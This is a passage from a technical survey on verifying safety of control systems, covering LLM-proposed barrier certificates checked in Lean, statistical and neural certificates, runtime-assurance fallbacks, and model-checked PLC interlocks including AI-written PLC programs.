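rate of change of x₂ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂

The plant starts at a distance of at most 0.6 from the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2). The language model proposed the controls u₁ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₂ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²), together with the barrier function B = 1 − x₁² − x₂². B is positive inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and negative outside it. This leaves four obligations:

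- The controls respect their limits. They do, because x/(1 + x²) always lies between −½ and ½.
- Every starting state is inside the circle. B is at least 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 at these states.
- Every forbidden state is outside the circle. The point (2, 2) is about 2.83 from the origin, so the nearest forbidden state is about 1.83 away.
- The plant cannot cross the circle from the inside. For this, B must be increasing at every point on the circle.

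Only the last obligation takes some work. The rate of change of B is:

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

On the circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1. Neither square exceeds 1, so the first two terms are at least x₁² and x₂², which add up to 1. The third term is at least −0.7, because x₁x₂ lies between −½ and ½ and the bracket lies between −1.4 and −1.2. The fourth term is never negative. B therefore rises at a rate of at least 0.3, so the plant stays inside the circle forever.

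The solvers proved the first three obligations but not this one. Two of the four solvers do not support cosines. The third needs a finite range for every variable, which the problem did not include, and the fourth ran out of time after 30 seconds. A person might have noticed that both coordinates lie between −1 and 1 on the circle, and given the third solver that range. The language model instead wrote a Lean proof much like the argument above. Its first two attempts failed because of a wrong lemma name and a misapplied lemma, and Lean accepted the third attempt.

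### Results on 105 systems

Cao and colleagues tested the method on 105 systems: 80 from the literature, 11 harder versions of known systems and 14 new ones. The new systems have five to ten state variables and non-polynomial dynamics. The table gives the number verified in each group. "First proposal" counts the systems that needed no feedback, and the next two columns give the results when the method could use only the solvers or only Lean.

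| Group | Systems | First proposal | Solvers only | Lean only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the literature | 80 | 54 | 53 | 57 | 66 |
| Harder versions | 11 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| New, 5 to 10 variables | 14 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| All | 105 | 63 | 57 | 60 | 81 |

The new group gives the clearest evidence about systems of five or more dimensions. The full method verified 8 of the 14 systems, compared with 5 without feedback and 1 with either type of checker alone. It verified 57 percent of the new systems and 83 percent of those from the literature, but the new systems are also harder in ways other than dimension.

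Giving the solvers more time made little difference. Cao and colleagues retested the 81 certificates that the full method had verified, using the solvers alone. The solvers confirmed 58 with a limit of 30 seconds per obligation and 59 with a limit of 15 minutes. The 59 included all 41 polynomial systems but only 18 of the other 40, whereas Lean alone verified 34 of those 40.

The systems in the 24 failed runs may still have certificates, because each run was limited to five proposals and 40 minutes. Ten runs ended when a call for a Lean proof timed out or the total time ran out, and in six the model produced no readable proposal in time. A stronger model or a longer limit would probably settle some of these cases.

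The successful proofs still depend on some software being correct. Lean accepts a proof only after a small core program has checked it, but a solver's result that no counterexample exists depends on a much larger program being correct. Of the 296 proof obligations behind the 81 certificates, the solvers settled 253 and Lean 43.

### Benchmarks that suited the solvers

Success rates also depend on which problems researchers choose. Cao and colleagues argue that older benchmarks reflect what solvers could handle more than what engineers need. They collected 233 test problems from earlier work and removed duplicates, close variants and problems that were simpler than they looked. Of the 29 problems with five or more state variables, only 7 remained. Nine of the 29 came from one paper and were versions of a single system.

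*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 100 systems with one to eight state variables. Claude Sonnet 4 found valid barrier functions for 41 systems from a single prompt, and for 90 when it could look up similar solved problems and use feedback from solvers. With the same help, GPT-4o went from 17 to 46.

Cao and colleagues kept only 32 of the 100 systems, and none of the nine with five or more variables. They removed 54 because the controller could cancel the nonlinear terms or because some of the variables added no real difficulty. One of Taheri and colleagues' examples has four variables, but two of them decay to zero without affecting anything else, and the other two form a linear system. The score of 90 is therefore weak evidence about plants with many interacting variables.

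Some earlier proofs also covered a slightly different problem from the one stated. Researchers left out a small region around the resting point, accepted a solver's answer to a loosened version of the problem, or replaced functions such as the cosine with polynomials. Taheri and colleagues' system used such approximations in some of its checks. Near zero, cos x is close to 1 − x²/2, but at x = 6 the cosine is 0.96 and the polynomial is −17. A proof that uses the polynomial holds for the real plant only if it accounts for this error.

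Cao and colleagues measured the effect of such shortcuts by running five existing tools on the 51 systems that at least one of them could handle. The tools verified 19 systems by their own standards, but only 11 of those results held under the exact conditions. The new method verified 40 of the 51 under those conditions, though it missed two that the older tools had verified.

### Neural networks as certificates

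A certificate can also be a neural network, which can represent more complicated safe sets than a short formula can. Researchers typically train the network on sampled states, use a verifier to find states where the network violates the conditions, add those states to the training data and repeat.

The final check is usually the bottleneck. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, speed it up by dividing the state space into small regions. In each region they calculate simple upper and lower bounds on the network's output, its slope and the plant's dynamics. The bounds are conservative, so if the barrier condition holds for the worst values within them, it is proved for the whole region. If it doesn't, they split the region and try again.

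This method can verify larger networks than solvers can, but a plant with more state variables may still need many more regions. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, the method verified 4 of the 8 systems it could handle, and all 4 results held under the exact conditions.

### Linear systems with a billion variables

Bak, Tran and Johnson analysed linear systems with up to a billion variables by calculating only the values needed to check safety. If a system of that size moves from state x to Ax at each step, the full matrix Aᵏ, which gives its state after k steps, would have 10¹⁸ entries and take up 8 exabytes.

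Suppose the plant is a block of metal divided into a billion cells. Only the starting temperature of one heater is uncertain, and the specification limits the temperature at one sensor. If the rest of the block starts at the temperature of its surroundings, one simulation is enough to check the specification. At each step, the sensor's temperature rise above the surroundings is a fixed multiple of the heater's initial rise, so the hottest possible start gives the highest reading. With ten uncertain heaters, ten simulations are enough, and a linear program finds the worst case from their results. Each simulation is feasible because a cell exchanges heat only with its neighbours, which makes almost every entry of the matrix A zero.

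However, if every cell had its own uncertain temperature and its own limit, the method would need a billion simulations. The results are also numerical calculations, subject to rounding and approximation errors, not formal proofs of the kind Lean checks.

### A statistical certificate for 500 variables

Nonlinear plants in which every variable affects many others offer no such shortcut. For these, Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, replace the exact proof with a statistical estimate. They start with a candidate Lyapunov function. An exact method has to prove that its rate of change is negative at every state in a region except the resting point. SCORE instead estimates the highest rate of change in the region:

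1. Many random searches move towards states where the rate of change is high.
2. The program divides the results into blocks and keeps the highest value from each.
3. It fits a distribution with a finite upper end to these values. This uses extreme value theory, which hydrologists also use to estimate the size of rare floods from yearly maximums. The upper end is the estimate of the highest rate anywhere in the region.
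4. It calculates an upper confidence limit for that estimate and accepts the certificate if the limit is below zero and the distribution fits the data.

The confidence level holds only if the searches have run long enough to sample the region in the right proportions and the highest point is an isolated peak without flat directions. Zanotta and colleagues do not prove that the searches run long enough, and they call the result a "conditional statistical certificate". If every search misses a narrow peak, the data will contain no sign of it. The method also needs a separate proof for a small region around the resting point.

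On a standard problem with two state variables, the exact method certified 95 percent of the true safe region. SCORE certified 83 percent with the same Lyapunov function and 37 percent with a simpler one of its own. Zanotta and colleagues also compared methods on larger systems, with a 10-minute limit. Methods that combined neural networks with solvers handled at most between 2 and 10 variables, and sum-of-squares programming, an exact method for polynomials, handled at most 20. SCORE accepted a certificate for a system with 500 variables at a nominal confidence level of 99.99 percent.

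That system was linear, however, and built to be stable. For a linear plant, solving a standard matrix equation gives a Lyapunov function directly, and an ordinary computer can do this for 500 variables in seconds. The test shows that the sampling procedure can run at that size, but not that SCORE can certify a 500-variable plant that is beyond exact methods.

The estimate also becomes more sensitive to small errors as the number of variables grows. The fitted distribution has a location μ, a scale σ and a shape ξ, and its upper end is at μ − σ/ξ. According to Zanotta and colleagues' theorem, ξ = −2/N for an ordinary smooth peak in N dimensions. The upper end is therefore σ above μ with two variables and 250σ above μ with 500, where ξ is −0.004. With 500 variables, an error of 0.004 in ξ could halve that distance or leave the distribution with no upper end.

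### Learned safe sets

Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, train neural networks to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi value function, which is negative where the controller cannot guarantee safety. They train backwards in time, beginning with the last part of the period and using each finished part as the starting point for the one before it.

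The largest test had 80 state variables, 79 of which the controller could influence. The system splits into smaller parts, so its exact solution is known. The network wrongly classified as successes 2.1 percent of the states from which the controller could not reach its goal. An earlier neural method had almost the same error rate, and a reinforcement learning method's was about 26 percent. Comparing the network with the exact solution measures its error on this system but does not prove anything about its error on systems whose solution is unknown.

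For two smaller systems, Feng and colleagues guaranteed, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, that at most 1 percent of the states in the certified set lead to failure. For a quadrotor with 13 state variables flying through a gate, the certified set covered only 3.65 percent of the state space, mainly because failure was already unavoidable from most of the other states. For two cars passing each other in a narrow gap, the set covered every starting state in the region of interest. In simulation, 286 of 100,000 runs from that region failed, or about 0.29 percent, which is within the 1 percent allowed.

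A network that labels an unsafe state safe can cause a crash, which is a more serious error than labeling a safe state unsafe. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) therefore train the network to underestimate the value function by a small margin ε. They prove that the exact solution of the altered problem never classifies an unsafe state as safe and is below the true value by at most ε times the length of the period, but a trained network only approximates that solution.

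Givens and colleagues also prove that an imperfect network can be corrected. If the network violates the governing inequality by at most δ everywhere, raising the threshold for "safe" by δ times the length of the period restores the guarantee. They estimated δ from 200,000 random points and got a limit that holds, with 99.9 percent confidence, on 99 percent of the sampled distribution. But the theorem requires the limit to hold everywhere, and the violation could be any size on the remaining 1 percent.

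In simulations, the method led to fewer collisions than the earlier methods it was based on, but it did not eliminate them. In one test with two aircraft and six state variables, one aircraft tried to hit the other, which started from states that an exact calculation had shown to be safe. With the new method, 7.8 percent of runs ended in a collision, compared with 9.8 percent for an earlier neural method and 16 percent without any safety system.

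Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, train one network to handle many arrangements of obstacles, so that a robot does not need a new calculation whenever an obstacle moves. They prove that obstacles beyond a certain distance cannot affect whether a state is safe, which lets the network ignore them. They also aim to make the network err on the side of safety, but they describe their safety theorem as a target for training, not a property of the trained network.

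Tests on physical machines usually give only empirical evidence. Feng and colleagues trained a safety system for model racing cars that takes a 128-by-128-pixel image as input. The system therefore has more than 16,000 inputs, although the car itself has only a few state variables. In simulation, the system had no collisions in 50 runs of 40 seconds each, while about half the runs without it ended in a collision. A physical car then completed 10 laps without a collision. At 95 percent confidence, 50 runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of almost 6 percent per run.

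### How far better AI moves the limit

Language models are most useful when a short proof exists but is hard to find. One of Cao and colleagues' new systems has eight variables arranged in a ring. Each variable xᵢ changes at the rate −3xᵢ + cᵢxᵢ₊₁, where cᵢ depends on the state but always lies between −1 and 1. Checking this system on a grid with 100 points per axis would mean checking 10¹⁶ points, but there is a short proof that it is stable. Let V be the sum of the squares of the variables. Its rate of change is −6V plus the sum of the terms 2cᵢxᵢxᵢ₊₁. Each of these terms is at most xᵢ² + xᵢ₊₁², so their sum is at most 2V. The rate of change of V is therefore at most −4V, which proves that the system settles at zero from any starting state.

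The same argument works for a ring of any length. The computation grows exponentially because of the grid, not the problem, so a model that finds the argument avoids that growth. A language model can also propose formulas of any form, whereas sum-of-squares methods are restricted to polynomials. That restriction can matter even for small systems. Cao and colleagues cite a paper on a stable two-variable system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function.

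Progress has been quick. Cao and colleagues' method verified 8 of the 10 systems that Taheri and colleagues had reported as unsolved the year before. Some of the improvement comes from the tools around the model. Cao and colleagues tested the model on 26 obligations whose first Lean proof had failed. It repaired 1 when it was told only that the proof had failed, 17 when it was given Lean's raw error messages, and 21 when the messages were sorted and came with suggestions of relevant lemmas.

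But an AI system is an algorithm, so the undecidability results and exponential lower bounds apply to it as they do to any other solver. A failed search may also leave it unclear whether a proof exists. If the tank's pump is too weak for the inflow, no certificate exists, and the useful result is a counterexample.

Proof search also cannot supply missing facts about the plant. All 105 systems came with their equations. A few had an unknown parameter, but the problem gave its range, and the certificate had to hold for every value in it. Cao and colleagues left random disturbances for later work and excluded hybrid models, such as a model of a tank with a pump that switches on and off.

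Givens and colleagues tested the effect of model errors in aircraft simulations by making the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the model assumed. The collision rate stayed about the same until the error in the speeds roughly matched the safety margin ε, and then it rose. A larger margin tolerated larger errors but also ruled out more safe states. Choosing the margin therefore requires knowing how wrong the model might be, which takes measurements of the real aircraft.

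## Narrowing a problem until it can be verified

Whether a problem meets the five conditions depends partly on where engineers draw its boundary. Controlling a town's water supply is an open-ended problem because it includes storms, burst mains and break-ins, but control of a single tank within it can be verified with a two-line proof. Engineers can carve a verifiable problem out of a larger one in several ways, each of which relaxes at least one of the conditions but has some drawback.

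### Bounds instead of exact values

Sound overapproximation relaxes the need for known dynamics by replacing exact values with ranges that must contain the true values. A model can fit closely without meeting this requirement. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the scheme of combining a world model, a specification and a verifier, mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulation represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. But the error had no certified limit, so a proof made in that simulation would not carry over to a real table.

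Measurements can supply the ranges. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, start with an ordinary model that predicts a single course of events and add uncertain terms to it. A linear program then finds ranges for these terms that cover every measured run while keeping the model's predictions as narrow as possible. For unmeasured runs, the guarantee is only probabilistic. If the tank's records contain 999 independent inflows from the same distribution, the next inflow has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the highest on record. At one step per minute, an average of 1.4 inflows would exceed it over the following day, so a careful engineer adds a margin above the recorded maximum.

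Safety margins that are harmless separately can rule out every controller when combined. The tank's true inflow is 2 to 4 cm per step, and its pump removes 6. Suppose the engineer allows for inflows of up to 5.5 cm and for a pump that removes only 5. Either margin alone would leave the pump stronger than the inflow. With both, the modelled level can rise by 0.5 cm per step even if the pump never stops, so a tank that starts at 50 cm can overflow after 101 steps. No controller is provably safe, although the real tank is in no danger. If a test shows that the pump removes at least 5.5 cm per step, the original switching rule is provably safe again.

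A wide predicted range can also mean that the model lacks a variable. In *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) fitted six models to a robot arm with six joints. The simplest described only the motion of each joint, while the most detailed added communication delays and the software that estimates the joint's speed. The most detailed model's predicted ranges were about 10 to 16 times narrower. Adding state variables can therefore be worth the extra computation.

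Liu and colleagues also found that when the model was too simple, the synthesis program often chose a controller that would have made the real arm unstable. The ranges were correct for the test runs, but the new controller would have set off motions that no test run contained. They therefore run each new controller, check whether the measurements still fit the model, and start again with the added data if they don't. This means the first runs happen before anyone knows whether the guarantee applies.

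The kind of fit also determines which proofs carry over. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff describe a pendulum that starts at rest and receives one nudge, to the left or to the right. A model that gives only the range of positions at each moment allows the pendulum to be on the left at one step and on the right at the next, which the real pendulum never does. That model is enough to prove that the pendulum never swings too far, but a specification about the order of events needs a model that reproduces whole runs, which usually requires wider ranges.

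### Splitting the plant

Decomposing a system into parts relaxes the need for a low state dimension. Ten connected tanks are far too many for a grid, but there is a short proof if engineers set a contract for each tank. A contract limits what a part receives from its neighbours and what it passes on. Suppose the tanks are identical and each pump empties into the next tank. The contract limits both the inflow and the outflow of each tank to between 0 and 6 cm per step. No pump can remove more than 6 cm, so the outflow limit always holds, and it implies the inflow limit for the next tank.

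Under this contract, the levels from 44 cm up to but not including 56 cm form an invariant set. Below 50 cm the pump is off, and the level rises by at most 6 cm. From 50 cm upwards the pump is on, and the level falls by at most 6 cm and cannot rise. The same argument covers all ten tanks and would cover any larger number.

The drawback of a contract is that it leaves out information. The first tank receives at most 4 cm per step, so in the long run it cannot pass on more than an average of 4 cm per step, and a second pump that removes 5 cm would keep up. But the contract allows 6 cm in every step, and under that assumption the 5 cm pump fails. If the contract also limited how often the first pump runs, the proof would work for the 5 cm pump, but it would be longer.

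Some splits lose nothing. In *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016), Chen, Herbert and colleagues require each part to be self-contained, meaning that changes in its variables depend only on those variables and the control. The parts may overlap. For example, a car moving at constant speed has two position coordinates and a heading as its state, and steering as its only control. One part contains the first coordinate and the heading, and the other contains the second coordinate and the heading.

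If the obstacle is a square, the car hits it only when both of the car's coordinates are in the square's range at the same moment. The controller can avoid a collision at that moment by keeping either coordinate out of range. A collision at that moment is therefore unavoidable from exactly those states where the controller can't keep either coordinate out of range, so the calculation can be split into two smaller ones, one for each coordinate. On a grid with 251 points per axis, the full calculation took about 80 minutes and the split one about 30 seconds. Chen, Herbert and Tomlin used the same approach to split a six-variable quadrotor model into two four-variable parts. At 100 points per axis, that reduces the memory needed from 8 terabytes to 1.6 gigabytes.

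The split can fail if trouble in either part is enough to make the car unsafe. Avoiding one wall may require a left turn while avoiding another requires a right turn. Analyzing each part alone would find a way out, but the car cannot turn both ways at once. If the parts have separate controls, this conflict cannot arise and the split is exact again. Chen and colleagues show that, with disturbances, the permitted splits still work but are slightly overcautious. The ten tanks have separate pumps, but they need contracts because each tank's level depends on whether the previous pump is running.

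Contracts can also come from measurements. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each part's model encloses the part's real behaviour, the connected model encloses the behaviour of the whole, even when the parts form a feedback loop. The researchers applied this to a car's brake system on a test bench, including a hydraulic unit whose inner workings they treated as unknown. Engineers can analyse each version of a part separately instead of analysing every complete system, which saves more work as the number of parts grows. Five parts with four versions each make 4⁵ = 1,024 complete systems, but engineers need to analyse only 20 part versions. But the statistical guarantees weaken when combined. If each of five models is correct with a probability of 99 percent,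 all five are correct with a probability of at least 95 percent.

### Leaving conditions out

Designers who restrict a system's operating domain don't have to bound every disturbance. The main proof covers only listed conditions, such as inflows of up to 4 cm, and the system must stop or hand over control when it leaves them. Chemical plants use emergency shutdown systems for this purpose. Stopping interrupts service and needs a separate proof.

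Suppose the tank has an inlet valve that takes five steps to close, and a storm raises the inflow to as much as 12 cm per step. The controller detects the storm after one step, starts the pump if it is off and begins to close the valve. In the worst case the pump was off, so the level was below 50 cm before that step and is now below 62 cm. With the pump running, the level rises by at most 6 cm in each of the next five steps, so it is below 92 cm when the valve shuts. The tank is safe, although the water kept out by the valve has to go somewhere else.

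With an inflow of 14 cm, the level could reach almost 104 cm before the valve shut. The main proof therefore doesn't cover the storm, but engineers still need a limit on how severe it can be. They also need to know how long a handover takes. If the valve started to close only after an operator took ten steps to respond, even the smaller storm could flood the tank.

The system must also recognise when it is leaving the domain, which is harder when the domain depends on what the model has learned. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and finds a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified until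 the robot has enough data.

### Approval for a limited time

A finite horizon reduces the need for a stationary environment, because the model only has to stay valid until the approval expires. A proof for a worn pump, for example, can cover just the time until its next inspection. If no new proof is ready by then, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that a shorter horizon is easier to verify but leaves less time to verify the next one. A one-hour approval is too short if renewing it takes 50 minutes and shutting down takes 20, because the shutdown would have to begin at minute 40, before the new proof was ready.

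Short approvals do not remove the risk that the model is wrong, and that risk adds up over successive renewals. A renewal without new measurements only repeats the old assumptions.

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues handle a known change, such as a replacement part, by widening the model's ranges by a cautious amount and then narrowing them with new measurements. This avoids rebuilding the model, but someone has to know that the part has changed and roughly how much difference it could make.

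Delgrange wants agents to make such updates themselves. When a corridor is blocked, a language model would revise the robot's task and write a new world model as a short program. A verifier would check the program and return any errors, and the robot would plan with the corrected version. A related proposal is to keep every world model that fits the data and accept a new policy only if it improves on the current one in all of them. Delgrange notes that existing methods of this kind need a lot of data and do not scale to general environments.

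This is a research agenda without experiments. Delgrange expects inconsistent programs, slow verification and errors that build up as the model drifts. A verifier can check whether a plan is safe in the new model, but only observation can show whether the model describes the warehouse. After only a few interactions, the model may be wrong, and a plan proved safe in it may be unsafe in the warehouse.

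### Running an unverified controller

An unverified program can run the plant as long as a fallback controller can still provably return the plant to safety. The system can then have more state dimensions if the check covers only what could happen from the current state.

Engineers call this arrangement the simplex architecture. Its traditional form has an unverified main controller, a verified fallback and a switch that must act before recovery becomes impossible. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) explains that a standard calculation produces the fallback and the switch if the plant and its limits are linear, but that there is no direct method for nonlinear plants. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) describes verified fallbacks for neural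 controllers on linear systems with more than 800 dimensions. The systems had bounded noise, and the guarantee holds with high probability for a fixed number of steps.

The black-box version does not require a verified fallback. It stores a plan, a sequence of commands that the plant could follow to safety, and repeats five operations at every step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller writes a plan that begins with this command and then tries to bring the plant to safety.
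3. A decision module checks the plan against a model of the plant. The plan passes only if every state along the way is acceptable and the plant stays safe when the last command repeats forever.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the old plan stays.
5. The plant carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module deletes that command unless it is the only one left.

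If the system starts with a safe plan, it always has one. At each step, it either switches to another safe plan or carries out one command of its current plan, the rest of which is still safe. This holds whatever the two controllers produce, so only the decision module and the model have to be correct. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the main controller always keeps control if its commands always leave a way to recover, the other controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts that plan.

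*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the check as looking at least two steps ahead. If two more steps under the main controller would take the plant out of the region from which the fallback can recover, the fallback takes over at the next step. In the tank, looking one step ahead may not be enough. Suppose commands reach the pump one step late, the pump is off and the level is 95 cm. After one step the level is at most 99 cm, which is acceptable. But if the main controller has ordered "off" again, the level can reach 103 cm after the next step. A check that looks two steps ahead allows "off" only up to 92 cm and otherwise orders "on" while there is still time.

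Two steps are enough here because the tank is already known to recover from any level up to 100 cm once the pump is running. In the version by Mehmood and colleagues, nobody has computed the recoverable region, so the decision module has to follow the whole plan to a state where the plant can remain.

They tested the scheme on simulated F-16s that flew towards one another across a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the decision module and a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft and 240 state variables, it was 1,500.5 feet. The module checked each plan by simulating it, which is enough only if the model is exact. In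 the 15-aircraft test, a small gust could have brought two aircraft closer than the minimum, though that minimum was three times the near-collision distance.

Mehmood and colleagues say that computing every reachable state is currently intractable for nonlinear systems of this size. But for seven simpler robots with linear dynamics and 28 state variables, the module could allow for disturbances and finish its calculation in about 2 milliseconds. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies a similar check to autonomous race cars. The safety controller takes over when the positions the car could reach overlap with an obstacle or with the positions an opponent's car could reach.

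### Getting to a safe state

A fallback needs enough time to act, a model that is valid near the edge of the safe region, and a safe state that the plant can reach. Whether it has enough time depends partly on computing speed. The laptop in the F-16 tests simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time. In the two seconds between decisions, it could simulate 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft, but only about 7 seconds each for 15 aircraft if it simulated them one after another. The stored plan remains available if the computation overruns, so an overrun is not dangerous in itself, but frequent overruns would take control away from the main controller.

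The outcome of a stored plan also becomes less certain the further ahead the plan reaches, because the plan does not react to new measurements. In one of the robot tests, each robot's position was uncertain by 0.1 units and its speed by 0.1 units per second. After 12 steps of 0.3 seconds, the position could be off by 0.46 units. The error stops growing if the plan ends with the robot standing still.

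A fallback takes over when the plant is close to its limits, where the model is often least accurate because most measurements come from ordinary operation. Liu and colleagues point out that deliberately testing unstable behaviour could endanger the robot and its operator. A fallback can also fail along with the main controller if both rely on the same faulty sensor.

The third requirement depends more on the plant than on how well it is engineered. A conveyor belt or a warehouse robot can usually stop and stay stopped, so every plan can end that way. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over and a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site. They propose that fast fixed-wing aircraft fly in circles that do not intersect, which gives people time to intervene. But an aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs out. A complete recovery plan therefore has to end with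 a landing, so the model must also cover the runway, the weather and other traffic.

Stopping a surgical robot in the middle of an operation does not make the patient safe in the way that parking makes a car safe. The robot can freeze, and a virtual boundary can keep its tool away from healthy tissue, but an open artery continues to bleed. If a pump that delivers anaesthetic stops, the patient begins to wake. The patient is safe only once the bleeding is under control and the wound is closed, which takes more surgery. A fallback for the whole operation would therefore have to be able to perform surgery, and the proof would need a model of how the patient responds. Engineers can avoid this by limiting the problem to the movement of one instrument, but then a surgeon has to be ready to take over.

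## Process control: tanks, reactors and safety interlocks

Engineers can verify some control tasks in a chemical plant far more easily than others. A safety interlock is simple logic that stops equipment or blocks an action when something dangerous happens, for example by closing a valve when a tank is nearly full. A regulator continually adjusts a single unit, such as a stirred reactor or a distillation column, to keep it near its target. Coordination means running many units together, or controlling a living culture in a bioreactor, to pursue goals such as yield and low cost.

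| Condition | Interlock | Single unit | Whole plant or living culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low state dimension | Many on-off signals, but regular logic | Often two to five variables after simplification | Many variables that affect one another |
| Known dynamics | The program is the model | Known approximately | Partly unknown, especially for living cells |
| Bounded disturbances | The proof can allow any input | Needs limits on feed, heat and flow | Useful limits are hard to set |
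| Stationary environment | The logic doesn't age, but sensors do | Fouling and catalyst ageing change the unit | Cultures change within days |
| No adversary outside the model | Fails if an attacker can change the program | The same | The same |

### Interlocks

Most interlocks run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that repeat a short cycle called a scan: read the inputs, run the program, set the outputs. Engineers can verify such a program with a model checker, a tool that searches for any combination of inputs and stored values that violates a requirement. If it shows that none exists, the requirement is proved. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, developed a model-checking platform for PLCs. Its staff have used the platform since 2019, and it has been open source since September 2020 (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022, *PLCverif*).

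Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2022) applied the tool to the system that keeps people away from the beam of CERN's Super Proton Synchrotron (*Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*). One function of about 700 lines determines whether the doors, emergency handles and access point of a zone are in a safe state. Its inputs and settings have about 2^1846 (10^555) possible combinations. The tool proved 16 versions of the requirement, one for each group of interlocked equipment, in 41 seconds.

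This is possible because a model checker doesn't have to try the combinations one by one. Suppose an interlock must stop a pump when any of 1,000 float switches trips. The switches have 2^1000 combinations, but if the program stops the pump whenever "switch 1 or switch 2 or … or switch 1,000" is true, its condition is the same as the requirement. Many variables are therefore less of an obstacle for regular logic than for continuous dynamics on a grid.

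A second function, about 1,200 lines long, controls the change between running the beam and letting people in. The tool found two errors in it. A 93-second check revealed that a variable was missing from the written specification, and a 147-second check exposed a bug in the rule for releasing an access key. CERN corrected the program before the system went into service. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), which describes a proposed successor to the tool, reports that manual review had missed violations the tool found in this system. But Fernández and colleagues also found functions with so many settings and inputs that the number of states became unmanageable.

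These proofs allow the inputs to take any values, so they need no equations for the plant and no limits on disturbances. This makes interlocks good candidates for verification, but it also means the proof covers only the logic. Suppose the water tank's pump has failed and an interlock starts to close the inlet valve when the level reaches 80 cm. The inflow is at most 4 cm per step and the valve takes five steps to close. The first reading of 80 cm or more could be almost 84 cm, and the level can rise by another 20 cm before the valve shuts, so it can exceed 100 cm and overflow the tank. A trip level of 76 cm would prevent this, but a model checker given only the program would accept either level.

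Parts of the program itself may be unknown to the people verifying it. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how CERN verified the access-control program of an accelerator at the GSI research centre in Germany. The team believes this was the first time one organisation had trusted another to verify a complete safety-critical PLC project. The program used functions whose code the manufacturer keeps secret, so the team rebuilt them from documentation and simulations, and checked that each copy behaved like the original in every simulated scenario. The proof of the whole program therefore depends partly on these tests, because a hidden function could still behave differently in a scenario that nobody simulated.

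### Language models as PLC programmers

Interlock programs are short, and their requirements are often already written as logical formulas, so they suit a system in which an AI writes the code and a separate tool verifies it. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system with seven language models on 117 small tasks. The models revised their programs using compiler errors and test runs, and CERN's tool then checked the final programs against requirements the models had not seen. On average, 72.6 percent of the programs passed, compared with 55.3 percent when the models worked without the added tools and instructions. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 82.1 percent.

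A program counted as passing if the checker proved at least 80 percent of its requirements. This threshold is reasonable for comparing programming systems, but an interlock with five requirements could pass even if it never stopped the pump at a high level. The checker also returned no verdict on any of the 174 requirements for programs that contained timers, which interlocks often use, for example to ignore a brief flicker in a sensor reading. This is a limitation of the tools, not a theoretical limit, and the GSI project did verify a program with time-dependent functions.

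Writing the requirements was difficult too. Tu and colleagues had to revise 53 of the 117 tasks before the test because of problems such as wrong constants, contradictions and vague wording. An AI that writes both the program and the requirements can make the same mistake in both. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that was supposed to hand a workpiece to a receiving device. The device could confirm receipt only after the program had released the workpiece, but the program waited for the confirmation before releasing it. The program would have waited forever, yet it passed its checks because the same AI system had written requirements with the same impossible order. At GSI, by contrast, separate teams wrote the requirements, wrote the program and verified it.

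Tests can miss errors that last only a few scans. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written programs with reference programs after every scan. About 84 percent of the programs compiled, but only 72 percent matched the reference throughout. In a set of 157 faulty programs, comparing only the final outputs would have missed 98. A temporary error could open a valve at the wrong moment, so a proof that the valve stays shut would have to cover every scan.

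### Regulating a single unit

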